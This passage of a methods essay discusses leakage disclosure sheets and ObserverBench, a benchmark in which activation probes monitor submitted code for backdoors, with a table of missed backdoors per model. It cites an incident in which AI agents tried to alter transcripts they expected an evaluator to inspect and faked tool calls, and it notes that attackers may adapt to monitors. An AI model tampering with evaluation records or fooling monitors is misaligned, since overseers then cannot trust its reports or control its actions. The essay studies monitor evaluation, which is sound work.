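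Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar case for their "model info sheets", in which researchers justify the absence of leakage. They describe the sheets as a middle ground, since reviewers rarely have time to reproduce results from code. They checked 12 papers on predicting civil war and found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models were better than an older statistical method. Correcting the errors eliminated that advantage in three of the papers and reduced it from 0.14 to 0.01 AUROC in the fourth. They judge that none of the errors was detectable from the papers alone and that the sheets would have made all of them detectable.

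This is good evidence that simple disclosures can expose serious errors, but it does not test whether reviewers would catch them. Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that a sheet may contain false statements and nobody can verify it without the code and data. A reporting card has the same weakness. It could also discourage exploratory work if reviewers treated every empty row as a fault, so journals would need to judge each row against the paper's claim.

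### Conditions that change after the test

Even a carefully frozen test may fail to predict how a method performs in use. For example, in an ObserverBench task about finding backdoors in submitted code, Erramilli compared two probes, one that read the model's activations after a request for a verdict and one that read them without such a request. About 15 of the 1,488 submissions contained a backdoor, and the controller could inspect 2 per cent of all submissions. The table gives the average number of backdoored submissions missed.

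| Model | Probe without a verdict request | Probe with a verdict request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.65 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.95 | 2.18 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.60 | 1.98 |

A team that chose its monitor on Qwen2.5 would have picked the worse of the two probes for Qwen3.5. The original Qwen2.5 test set also did not show the difference between the probes, because half of its submissions had backdoors, which let both probes fill the inspection budget with correct alarms.

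Attackers may also change their behaviour once they know about a monitor, or tamper with its inputs. Erramilli cites a July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which AI agents tried to alter transcripts they believed an evaluator would inspect, and faked some tool calls. ObserverBench's task cards list who controls each source of information, but the current tasks assume the information is genuine and attacks do not adapt.

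These are strong reasons to limit the claim, but they do little to justify abandoning frozen tests. If researchers adjust a method using the test answers, its score may not even predict performance on new inputs of the same kind. A frozen test can at least support a claim about the models and conditions it covered.

Researchers can test a wider range of those conditions without repeating the whole experiment. Erramilli reused the saved scores from the backdoor task to simulate attack rates from 1 to 50 per cent and inspection budgets from 0.5 to 10 per cent. A trial on live traffic, like Anthropic's shadow deployment of its weapons classifier, can show whether a threshold produces the expected number of alarms. Neither method tests the monitor against an attacker who adapts. That requires people or other models to try to defeat it. A developer making a deployable claim should therefore name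 the model, the kind of inputs and the attacks tested, and repeat the test when any of these changes.
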